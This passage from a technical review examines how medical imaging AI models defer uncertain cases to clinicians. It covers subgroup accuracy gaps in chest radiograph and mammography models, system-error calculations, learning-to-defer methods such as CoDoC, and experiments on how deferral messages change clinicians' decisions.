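Differences between racial groups may also be mostly of this kind. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest radiograph models, each with one cut-off for all patients. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups within either MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert. But false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models on MIMIC-CXR and 54 on CheXpert. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points on MIMIC-CXR and 6 on CheXpert.

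Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% for White patients. Median sensitivity was also lower for Hispanic or Latino patients, at 50% compared with 70%. Both differences would be expected if the networks gave Hispanic or Latino patients lower scores overall. Pretraining the networks on racially balanced data did not remove the gap in false positive rates.

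Lotfinia and colleagues did not test deferral, but lower scores would probably make "absent" answers more confident, including the wrong ones, so the model would defer fewer of the cases in which it missed disease in that group. They also did not test new thresholds, but they cite earlier work in which separate thresholds for different radiograph views reduced a racial gap in missed disease. This suggests that a hospital may not always need a separate threshold for each race.

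The evidence for equal ranking is also incomplete. In MIMIC-CXR, the median racial difference in AUROC was 0.060, but the test could typically detect only differences above about 0.08. It may therefore have missed some real differences in ranking.

### What a new threshold cannot fix

Changing a model's cut-off reduces either missed disease or false alarms but increases the other. If the model has higher rates of both in one group than in another, changing the cut-off cannot bring both down to the other group's rates. To do that, the model has to get better at ranking that group's images with disease above those without.

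A model's accuracy can vary with breast density, for example. *A Density-Informed Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Improving Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) tested a mammography model on 324 women. Sensitivity was 96% in fatty breasts and 68% in dense ones, and specificity was 90% and 83%, respectively. The percentages imply that the model missed one of 27 cancers in fatty breasts and nine of 28 in dense breasts. These numbers are small, but larger studies also find that models do worse on dense tissue.

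*Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025), which included 1,368 cancers, found consistent performance across age, race and ethnicity. AUROC was 0.90 for the second-densest breast category and 0.87 for the densest, although the second estimate was less certain. The model also did worse on non-invasive cancers (0.85) than on invasive ones (0.94). *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) tested how well a model predicted radiologists' suspicion ratings on the EMBED dataset. The model did worse as breast density increased, and its performance was lower for Asian and for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women.

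There is less evidence about equipment. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) found that sensitivity on EMBED was about 6% lower for the angled side view than for the view from above, but found no significant difference on a second dataset. Most EMBED images in the study came from one scanner model, so it provides little evidence about other models.

None of these mammography studies tested deferral. Lower accuracy in dense breasts would do less harm if the model were also less confident about the cancers it missed, because radiologists would then receive those cases. Until someone measures the model's confidence on those cancers, a program could send every mammogram of dense breasts to radiologists. In the study of 324 women, 48% had dense breasts, so this rule would roughly halve the mammograms the model could read alone.

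Age can also affect ranking on chest radiographs. Lotfinia and colleagues found that AUROC differed significantly by age within hospitals for 64 of their 117 models. The shortcut in CheXpert-device could be another ranking problem. If a network gives the same low score to healthy patients and to patients with an effusion but no tube, lowering the cut-off would flag both groups. Deferring every patient without a tube would protect those with effusions but would also send all the healthy patients to a radiologist.

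*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* shows how much the benefit of new thresholds can vary between datasets. On VinDr-CXR, giving more weight to rare findings and small groups in training, then adjusting the thresholds, reduced the share of findings missed in the worst age group from 82% to 13%. On MIMIC-CXR, the share of rare findings missed fell only from 87% to 74% with new thresholds. Lower thresholds also tend to cause more false alarms, so a hospital should check both missed findings and false alarms before adopting them.

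Even when a new threshold could work, setting one for each group takes many labeled images. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate sensitivity in a group that makes up 15% of its patients, and 10% of that group has the finding. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the hospital needs about 35 positive cases for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. Finding them would take about 2,300 radiographs from all patients, and estimating how much disease the model misses after deferral could take more.

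The labels must also be equally reliable for every group. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of breast density classification, found that setting a threshold with biased labels could substantially harm performance for one or all groups. If the local reports often omit effusions in patients without tubes, a hospital that sets its threshold from those reports will count the model as correct when it misses the same effusions.

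## How do tests represent the clinician who receives the deferred cases?

A model can reach a very low selective risk by deferring its hard cases, but clinicians must still read them. If clinicians are often wrong about these cases too, deferral only moves errors from the model to the clinician. A test of the whole system therefore needs clinicians' answers as well as the model's. Researchers either replay decisions that real readers recorded earlier or simulate a reader who is right with a chosen probability, so no clinician actually receives a deferred case.

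### Adding up the errors

The error rate of the model and clinician together is

system error = coverage × selective risk + deferral rate × clinician's error rate on the deferred cases

The last term needs the clinician's error rate on the deferred images rather than their average rate, because images that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In the earlier example of 1,000 radiographs, the model made 28 errors and the radiologist made 30 on the 300 deferred images, for a total of 58. If the same radiologist would misread 68 of the full 1,000, applying that average rate of 6.8% to the deferred images would predict only 20 errors on them, and a total of 48.

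The table extends the example to other deferral rates.

| Radiographs deferred | Selective risk | Model's errors | Radiologist's errors | System errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 6.9% | 62 | 14 | 76 |
| 200 | 5.0% | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| 300 | 4.0% | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| 600 | 3.3% | 13 | 48 | 61 |
| 1,000 | none retained | 0 | 68 | 68 |

Increasing deferrals from 300 to 600 lowers selective risk, but the whole system makes three more errors because the radiologist makes 18 errors on the extra 300 radiographs, where the model would have made 15. The radiologist would also have twice as many radiographs to read. A risk–coverage curve would not show the additional errors.

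Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), found such an optimum using recorded assessments from 66 doctors, about 14 for each examination. The task was to classify ovarian tumors on ultrasound, with tissue results as the reference standard. At its best coverage, every model they tried did better combined with the doctors than the model or the doctors did alone. Referring more cases than that made the results worse.

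The best coverage was much less certain. It was 60% with one method and 95% with another, which means referring about 111 or about 14 of the 278 patients in the test set. With so few patients, chance could easily change which coverage came out best. Images from unfamiliar hospitals or ultrasound machines needed more referrals for the best results, and Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold set at the original sites may not suit a new site.

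System error averages the benefit of deferral over all patients, so it can also make deferral look less useful than it is. In the example, the radiologist makes 42 fewer errors than the model on the 300 deferred images, a gain of 14 percentage points for those patients but only 4.2 points overall. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring the gain directly on the deferred cases. If nobody has kept the model's answers on those cases, the researchers compare patients just above and just below the deferral threshold, who should be similar except that the clinician answered for one group and the model for the other.

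Palomba and colleagues tested deferral on chest radiographs with recorded human readings for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. When the system deferred 20% of the images, the human reader was about 21 percentage points more accurate on them than the model, which raised accuracy across all images by about 4 points. The gain was 26 points for male patients, but for female patients it was smaller and not statistically significant at any deferral rate. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefited men but not women. That is stronger than the evidence allows, since a nonsignificant gain may still be real, but the result is a good reason to calculate system error separately for each patient group.

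### Training the rule on both sets of errors

Learning to defer makes the system error itself the target of training. Mozannar and Sontag set out the objective in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. With g(x) as before, let a be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let b be the same for the expert. Then

system error = E[a · g(x) + b · (1 − g(x))]

Training adjusts the model's answers and the deferral rule together to minimize this. The ideal rule defers an image when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. Chow's rule is the special case in which deferral carries the same penalty for every image.

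Networks learn through small adjustments, and a count of errors does not change smoothly enough to guide them. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the network an extra output, "defer", next to the possible diagnoses. All the outputs sum to 1, and training minimizes

loss = −log p(y) − (1 − b) · log p(defer)

where p(y) is the output for the true diagnosis. If the expert was wrong about a training image, the second term disappears and the network only learns the diagnosis. If the expert was right, a higher "defer" output also lowers the loss. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being present and the expert is right about 90% of such images. The ideal outputs are 0.8/1.9 for "present", 0.2/1.9 for "absent" and 0.9/1.9 for "defer", or 0.42, 0.11 and 0.47, so the network defers. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing this loss leads to the ideal rule, provided the network is flexible enough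 and has enough data.

A simpler method trains the classifier on its own, trains a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, and defers when the expert's estimated probability of being right is higher than the classifier's. Joint training can be more accurate when data are scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and a simulated expert who could recognize five of ten kinds of object, the system was 70% accurate with joint training and 62% accurate with two separate models.

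### Invented experts on CheXpert

CheXpert's large training set contains no decisions by individual readers, so Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert. This expert is right with probability p if the radiograph's label includes a support device and q otherwise. They reasoned that a patient with a device may have a medical history that the expert knows. In the main experiment, p was 1 and q was 0.7.

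For five findings, the best system AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher with joint training than with the two-model method. Averaged over the five findings and all coverage levels, joint training led by about 0.015 when p was 1 and q was 0.7, and by about 0.011 when both were 0.7 and there was no pattern to learn. The expert's pattern therefore explains only part of the advantage. One possible reason for the rest is that the team tuned a setting of its own method to maximize system AUROC.

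An experiment like this can show that training will find a pattern in an expert's errors if one exists and is visible in the image, but not that real radiologists have such a pattern. The simulated expert is also as likely to misread an obvious effusion as a faint one, so the experiment leaves out the main danger of deferral, which is that cases hard for the model are also hard for clinicians. Because the researchers treated the dataset's software-generated labels as correct, an expert with p = 1 repeats every labeling mistake on radiographs with devices.

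In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) simulated a radiologist whose accuracy changes over the working week. Their rule defers when the radiologist's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. One version has a separate "defer" output for each of 25 time slots in the week. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and receives feedback on whether the radiologist's recent answers were right. Average system AUROC over 14 CheXpert findings was 0.791 for a rule that ignored time, 0.835 with the time slots and 0.830 with the recurrent network.

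The weekly pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely each draft matched the version a senior colleague had reviewed. That match is only loosely related to diagnostic accuracy. Mou and colleagues rescaled the pattern to the accuracy of CheXpert's individual readers, about 70% to 89%, and found that the drift was then too small to change the deferral decisions. They then exaggerated the pattern until accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, which they call a stress test. The rise of 0.044 is therefore not an estimate of the benefit in a hospital. The realistic version, which they discarded, is more informative for a hospital and suggests that an adaptive rule would make little difference.

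Real drift may sometimes be larger. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which the specificity of 197 radiologists reading mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their experiments with everyday photographs suggest that an invented expert can be a fair substitute for a real one if it copies a particular person. They modeled three experts on crowd workers whose accuracy had drifted. The recurrent network gained 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points with the invented experts, and 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points with the workers' actual answers. Nobody has a comparable record of answers from the CheXpert radiologists.

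### Real radiologists on 500 radiographs

The CheXpert test set includes recorded answers from three radiologists, which can stand in for the clinician's. Alur and colleagues found no significant difference between the radiologists and the eight competition models in overall performance at detecting atelectasis. But among the 148 patients whom all eight models had called positive, the models could not distinguish patients with atelectasis from those without it, while all three radiologists could to some extent. At least two of the radiologists also outperformed the models on a sizable minority of patients for pleural effusion and consolidation.

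A rule that deferred cases on which the models disagreed would have kept all 148 patients. But handing them to a radiologist would hardly have reduced errors. The published percentages imply that 106 of them had atelectasis and 42 did not, which gives these counts:

| Who answers for the 148 patients | False alarms | Missed atelectasis | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight models | 42 | 0 | 42 |
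| Reader 1 | 24 | 17 | 41 |
| Reader 2 | 22 | 29 | 51 |
| Reader 3 | 34 | 7 | 41 |

Deferral would have prevented one error with two of the readers and added nine with the third, and all three readers would have missed disease that the models caught. Alur and colleagues scored performance by the correlation between answers and truth. A model that labels every patient positive scores zero on this measure, regardless of how many are ill.

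Their method uses the reader's opinion as extra evidence, not necessarily as the final answer. When reader 1 cleared a patient in this group, the chance that the patient was free of atelectasis rose from 28% to 51%, which is useful to know but a poor basis for sending the patient home.

### Recorded decisions from screening

The largest test with recorded clinical decisions is of CoDoC, a system described by Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic model, leaving it unchanged and using only its score. Developers supply past cases with the score, the clinicians' decision and the true outcome. CoDoC then estimates how well the model and the clinicians do at each score, smooths the estimates, and defers cases in the range of scores where the clinicians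 do better. A separate setting determines how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity.

The British test replayed decisions on 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC appears twice for each way of reading because the team tuned it once for specificity and once for sensitivity.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
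| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with double reading, for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

Deferring uncertain cases to double reading performed better than double reading alone and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%.

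Dvijotham and colleagues also describe deferral to a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 15% of one reader's workload. This claim is less convincing because, with the setting for specificity, deferral found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers than double reading did. In their statistical test, they counted a loss of up to 5 percentage points in sensitivity as no worse.

In a US dataset with a different model, CoDoC matched the single reader's sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, and halved the radiologist's reading. That sensitivity probably means 29 of 30 cancers were detected. The dataset counted only cancers confirmed by biopsy within 120 days, so a cancer that the radiologist overlooked would usually count as a healthy case. This makes the radiologist's recorded performance better than it actually was.

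At another US site, where the population was new to the AI, sensitivity rose from 50.0% for the reader alone to 56.9% for the reader and AI combined, with specificity almost unchanged. Radiologists at this site could also consult tomosynthesis images that the model did not receive. Recorded clinical decisions reflect such extra information, which radiologists usually lack when they read images for a research dataset.

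For tuberculosis, the team used chest radiographs from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, with recorded readings from three radiologists, and judged accuracy against a laboratory test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three commercial AI systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, and sent between a quarter and a third of the images to a radiologist. It did not improve on the two most accurate systems. To check whether a better rule could have, the team fitted a rule with up to ten separate score ranges for deferral to the test data itself. This rule hardly beat the AI alone, even with the unfair advantage of being fitted to the test data, so no rule based only on the score could have helped much.

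Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the medical settings as hypothetical. For example, the tests assume that clinicians would have made the same decisions if they had known that the model had deferred, which may be false.

### Deferral with or without advice

Sun and colleagues describe their study of guided deferral as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real human readings, though CoDoC had already been tested with recorded human decisions. Their study pooled the real readers in Collab-CXR into one imaginary reader, which may have been more reliable than any one radiologist on duty.

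The system that could also pass the model's suggestion to the clinician reached 97.5% accuracy and deferred 38.2% of the decisions. Ordinary learning to defer reached only 92.0%, no better than the model alone. Even a guided rule that received only the name of the finding matched the best result. Such a rule makes the same deferral decision about a given finding on every radiograph. If it defers any finding, a radiologist has to open every image, so the rule could improve accuracy without reducing the number of images radiologists read.

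It is also unclear whether the advice caused the gain. The team repeated the experiment on CheXpert and VinDr-CXR with real unaided readings, but simulated both the model and the readers with AI help. In all but 7–14% of the simulated cases, the aided reader's accuracy lay between the model's and the unaided reader's. In those cases, either the model or the unaided reader is the better choice, and ordinary learning to defer already offers both. Yet accuracy on CheXpert was 98.8% with the guided option and 95.0% without it. Much of that gap probably reflects how well each rule was trained. Sun and colleagues suspect that the ordinary version overfitted on Collab-CXR.

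### When a learned rule is worth the data

A learned deferral rule can help only if the model and the readers are better at different cases and the rule can identify which cases those are. A hospital can check this with little effort by replaying its own recorded decisions and calculating system error at every deferral rate. It can also repeat the tuberculosis test by fitting a very flexible rule to the same cases used to evaluate it. If that rule barely improves on the model alone, further work on the same scores will not help.

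Collecting the data is the main burden, since every case needs a reader's decision and a reliable outcome. For the British test, Dvijotham and colleagues had 60,755 such examinations, including 1,198 cancers, for tuning and choosing the rule. The first US dataset provided only 26 cancers for tuning. CoDoC's smoothing helped when the tuning set was small, but with plenty of data CoDoC did about as well as a plain search for two thresholds, the approach used in the German simulation. The evidence for rules that learn from the whole image is weaker because it comes mostly from tests with invented experts.

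A rule also reflects the habits of the readers whose decisions it was trained on. In the British test, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, including those whose decisions it had not been trained on, but all of them worked in one national screening program. The three CheXpert readers differed enough that deferring the same 148 patients would have had almost no net effect with reader 1 and would have been harmful with reader 2. Developers should therefore test a rule on readers left out of its training, and a hospital should repeat the test when its staff changes.

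Mammography screening programs already store double readings and can follow women for years, so learning a simple deferral rule from the model's score is worth the effort for them. Most chest radiograph services have no comparable records. They would do better to start with an ordinary confidence threshold and have their own radiologists read a sample of both retained and deferred images, with an independent panel to decide the correct diagnosis.

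## Do clinicians decide as usual after being told that the model has deferred?

Tests that replay recorded decisions assume that clinicians read deferred cases as they would without a model. In practice, the clinician would know that a model had deferred the case. The day's list would also contain fewer easy cases, because the model would have removed many of them. Either difference could make the clinician more or less accurate than in the records.

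### An experiment with hospital clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians were asked to diagnose and treat acute respiratory failure, a sudden and severe breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways). A patient may have any combination of them, and each has its own standard treatment, so clinicians made three yes-or-no treatment decisions per case. The 45 cases came from real patients and included the chest radiograph, medical history, examination findings and laboratory results. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to determine the correct diagnoses.

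Each clinician handled nine cases online, the first three without a model. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the model's predictions for all three causes and 134 to see only some of them. Those 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld prediction. Before continuing, they had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the model rated the condition as likely, and that they should judge for themselves.

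The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Of the model's 135 predictions, they withheld 28 and showed 107. About 11% of the withheld predictions were correct, compared with 91% of those shown. A real confidence score would rarely separate correct from incorrect predictions this well. The design therefore separates how clinicians respond to a deferral from how well a score chooses which cases to defer.

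The table covers only the decisions affected by those 28 predictions. Each figure comes from a separate statistical model, so the accuracy cannot be calculated exactly from the error rates.

| | No model | All predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Needless treatments given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
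| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Seeing mostly wrong predictions made clinicians miss more needed treatments and give more needless ones. When the model deferred instead, clinicians no longer gave the extra needless treatments, but they still missed about as many needed ones. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not.

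The evidence is weaker than these treatment figures suggest. Jabbour and colleagues chose diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data, and accuracy after deferral was almost the same as without the model (62% against 63%), as is assumed in retrospective tests. Clinicians seemed more inclined to judge a condition absent after deferral, with more missed diagnoses and fewer false ones, but neither difference from the no-model baseline was significant.

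Deferral also improved treatment accuracy across all decisions combined. On the 107 decisions for which both groups saw a prediction, accuracy was 76% without the model, 81% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 83% for those who saw deferrals on the other decisions. Over all decisions, weighted by their number, the figures were about 73%, 75% and 77%. A replay that assumed clinicians would do as well on the withheld decisions as they did without the model would have predicted about 79%, which is modestly too high and does not show the increase in missed treatments.

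### Why clinicians might miss more disease

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* indicates how much harm such a belief could do. Median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that a mammogram was negative, and readers spent less time looking at the cancers. A deferral is a weaker signal than a wrong "negative", so its effect should be smaller.

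The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely because it comes to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral on pneumonia may settle on heart failure. This could happen with any chest radiograph model that defers one finding at a time. Deferring the whole radiograph would avoid this but would give clinicians more to read. The experiment did not test that option.

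Earlier experience with decision-support tools may also matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without the model to 43% with deferral. Among the 78 who had, missed treatments rose from 35% to 37%. Clinicians may learn what a deferral means by using such tools. However, those who had used the tools were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

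The study has other limits as evidence about radiology. Every clinician saw the cases without a model first, and no control group continued without one, so fatigue later in the survey could explain part of the change. The cases were written summaries, and clinicians might take more care with real patients. Training consisted of a short example and one question. About 95% of the participants practiced hospital medicine, so they were used to combining a radiograph with other evidence to choose a treatment. Radiologists, whose job is to search images, may respond differently.

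Even so, an effect of this size could cancel the benefit of deferral. In the earlier example of 1,000 radiographs, the system made 58 errors, 30 of them by the radiologist on the 300 deferred cases. Suppose 100 of the deferred patients have the finding and the radiologist misses 20 of them. If the deferral message raises the miss rate by 11 percentage points, as in the experiment, the radiologist misses 31 and the system's total rises to 69 errors, compared with 68 if the radiologist had read all 1,000 radiographs without a model. If misses instead rise by about a third, the same proportion as in the experiment, the total is 65 and most of the benefit is still lost.

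### What the deferral message should include

An earlier experiment found that a deferral message can improve people's accuracy. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person judged 80 images that a model had deferred, 20 each with a notice of the deferral, the model's prediction, both or neither. The researchers chose images so that the model was right on exactly half.

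| Share of answers that were right | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No deferral notice | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral notice | 61.9% | about 59% |

The two figures for "prediction shown" are derived from the published averages. Telling people that the model had deferred raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, perhaps because they expected a hard image and concentrated more. Showing them the model's prediction lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

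The prediction did harm because people and the model tended to fail on the same images. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the images the model classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it got wrong. Correct predictions often matched what participants already thought, while wrong ones came when they were unsure and easier to sway. This is a reason for caution about guided deferral, which shows clinicians the model's suggestion on the cases where the model is least reliable.

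If the notice had the same relative effect on the radiologist in the example, it would prevent two or three of the 30 errors on deferred cases, so a replay would slightly understate accuracy. The clinical experiment showed the opposite bias. The difference may arise because each wildlife image involved only one question, so when the model deferred, there were no other predictions to distract from the missing one. The comparison also differed, because participants in the wildlife study knew they were working with a model even when an image carried no message. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

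A clinic could measure the effect of the deferral notice by hiding it on a random half of deferred cases and comparing clinicians' errors with and without it. It should count missed disease and false alarms separately, because the clinical experiment found a change in only one of them.

### Reading lists with more cancer or harder cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases a reader sees, which can affect how readily the reader flags an image. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested this with 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. The readers did not know the proportion. Double reading without AI found 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% when other radiologists had read the same mammograms in ordinary screening. But specificity fell from 98% to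 67%, so needless recalls rose from 6 to 124 among the 379 healthy women.

The researchers believe that readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more willing to flag a mammogram. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the study radiologists had no earlier images for comparison and their decisions did not affect real women. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* found the same pattern, with readers missing cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%, but it too compared real work with an artificial reading session.

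Cancer would be much rarer among mammograms deferred in screening than in these test sets. If 0.6% of women have cancer and a model clears 65% of mammograms without missing any cancers, 1.7% of the remaining women have cancer. The shift should therefore be much smaller than in the Swedish study, though probably in the same direction. If so, replaying ordinary screening decisions would underestimate both the cancers found and the false alarms.

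A model that also recalls women with obvious cancers may not raise prevalence on the deferred list. In the Dutch simulation by Verboom and colleagues, cancer was slightly less common among the uncertain examinations than among those the model decided. The uncertain examinations were harder to read, though, and Verboom says in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* (Allegretto) that radiologists made more mistakes on them. A replay accounts for that difficulty because it uses the errors recorded on those same examinations, but it cannot show how readers would behave on a list without the obvious cancers.

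A few additional false alarms can use up the time a model saves. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* assumes one minute for each reading and 60 minutes for each recalled woman's assessment. In a program with double reading, a model that cleared half of all mammograms would save 100 minutes per 100 women. Fewer than two additional recalls per 100 women would cancel that saving.

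Recall rose from 4.8% to 5.5% in AITIC, the Spanish trial in which software cleared the low-risk mammograms, according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, reports that the trial did not show recall to be no worse than with standard reading. Removing low-risk mammograms from the radiologists' list may have contributed to the rise, but the radiologists also had AI support. The additional recalls found about one cancer for every seven women, roughly the same yield as standard reading. If radiologists had become quicker to recall women, the yield would probably have been lower, so AI support seems the likelier explanation for much of the rise.

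### Effort and fatigue

A shorter list may still be tiring. Eisemann and colleagues found in Germany that the mammograms a model clears are the quickest to read, so the radiologist would no longer have easy cases between the difficult ones. No study appears to have measured fatigue on such a list. If fatigue lowers accuracy, replaying the original readers' decisions will overestimate how accurate radiologists would be, because the original readers saw the difficult cases among many easy ones. Reading fewer cases in total could instead reduce fatigue.

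Deferral might also change how people use the model's advice on other cases. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied 455 people who made eight financial decisions with AI advice. For about half of them, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, when everyone received advice, people who rated their own expertise highly followed it 53% of the time if the AI had earlier withheld some, and 38% if it had not. They also reported less mental effort. Everyone else followed it 68% and 73% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

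Clinicians may not feel the same relief. In the experiment on respiratory failure, they rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without a model). The financial advice was also always sound, so following it more often could only help. If a model makes mistakes, clinicians who accept its advice more often would accept more of its errors as well as more of its correct answers. A replay of unaided decisions could therefore overestimate or underestimate performance on the cases the model does not defer too, if clinicians see its advice on them.
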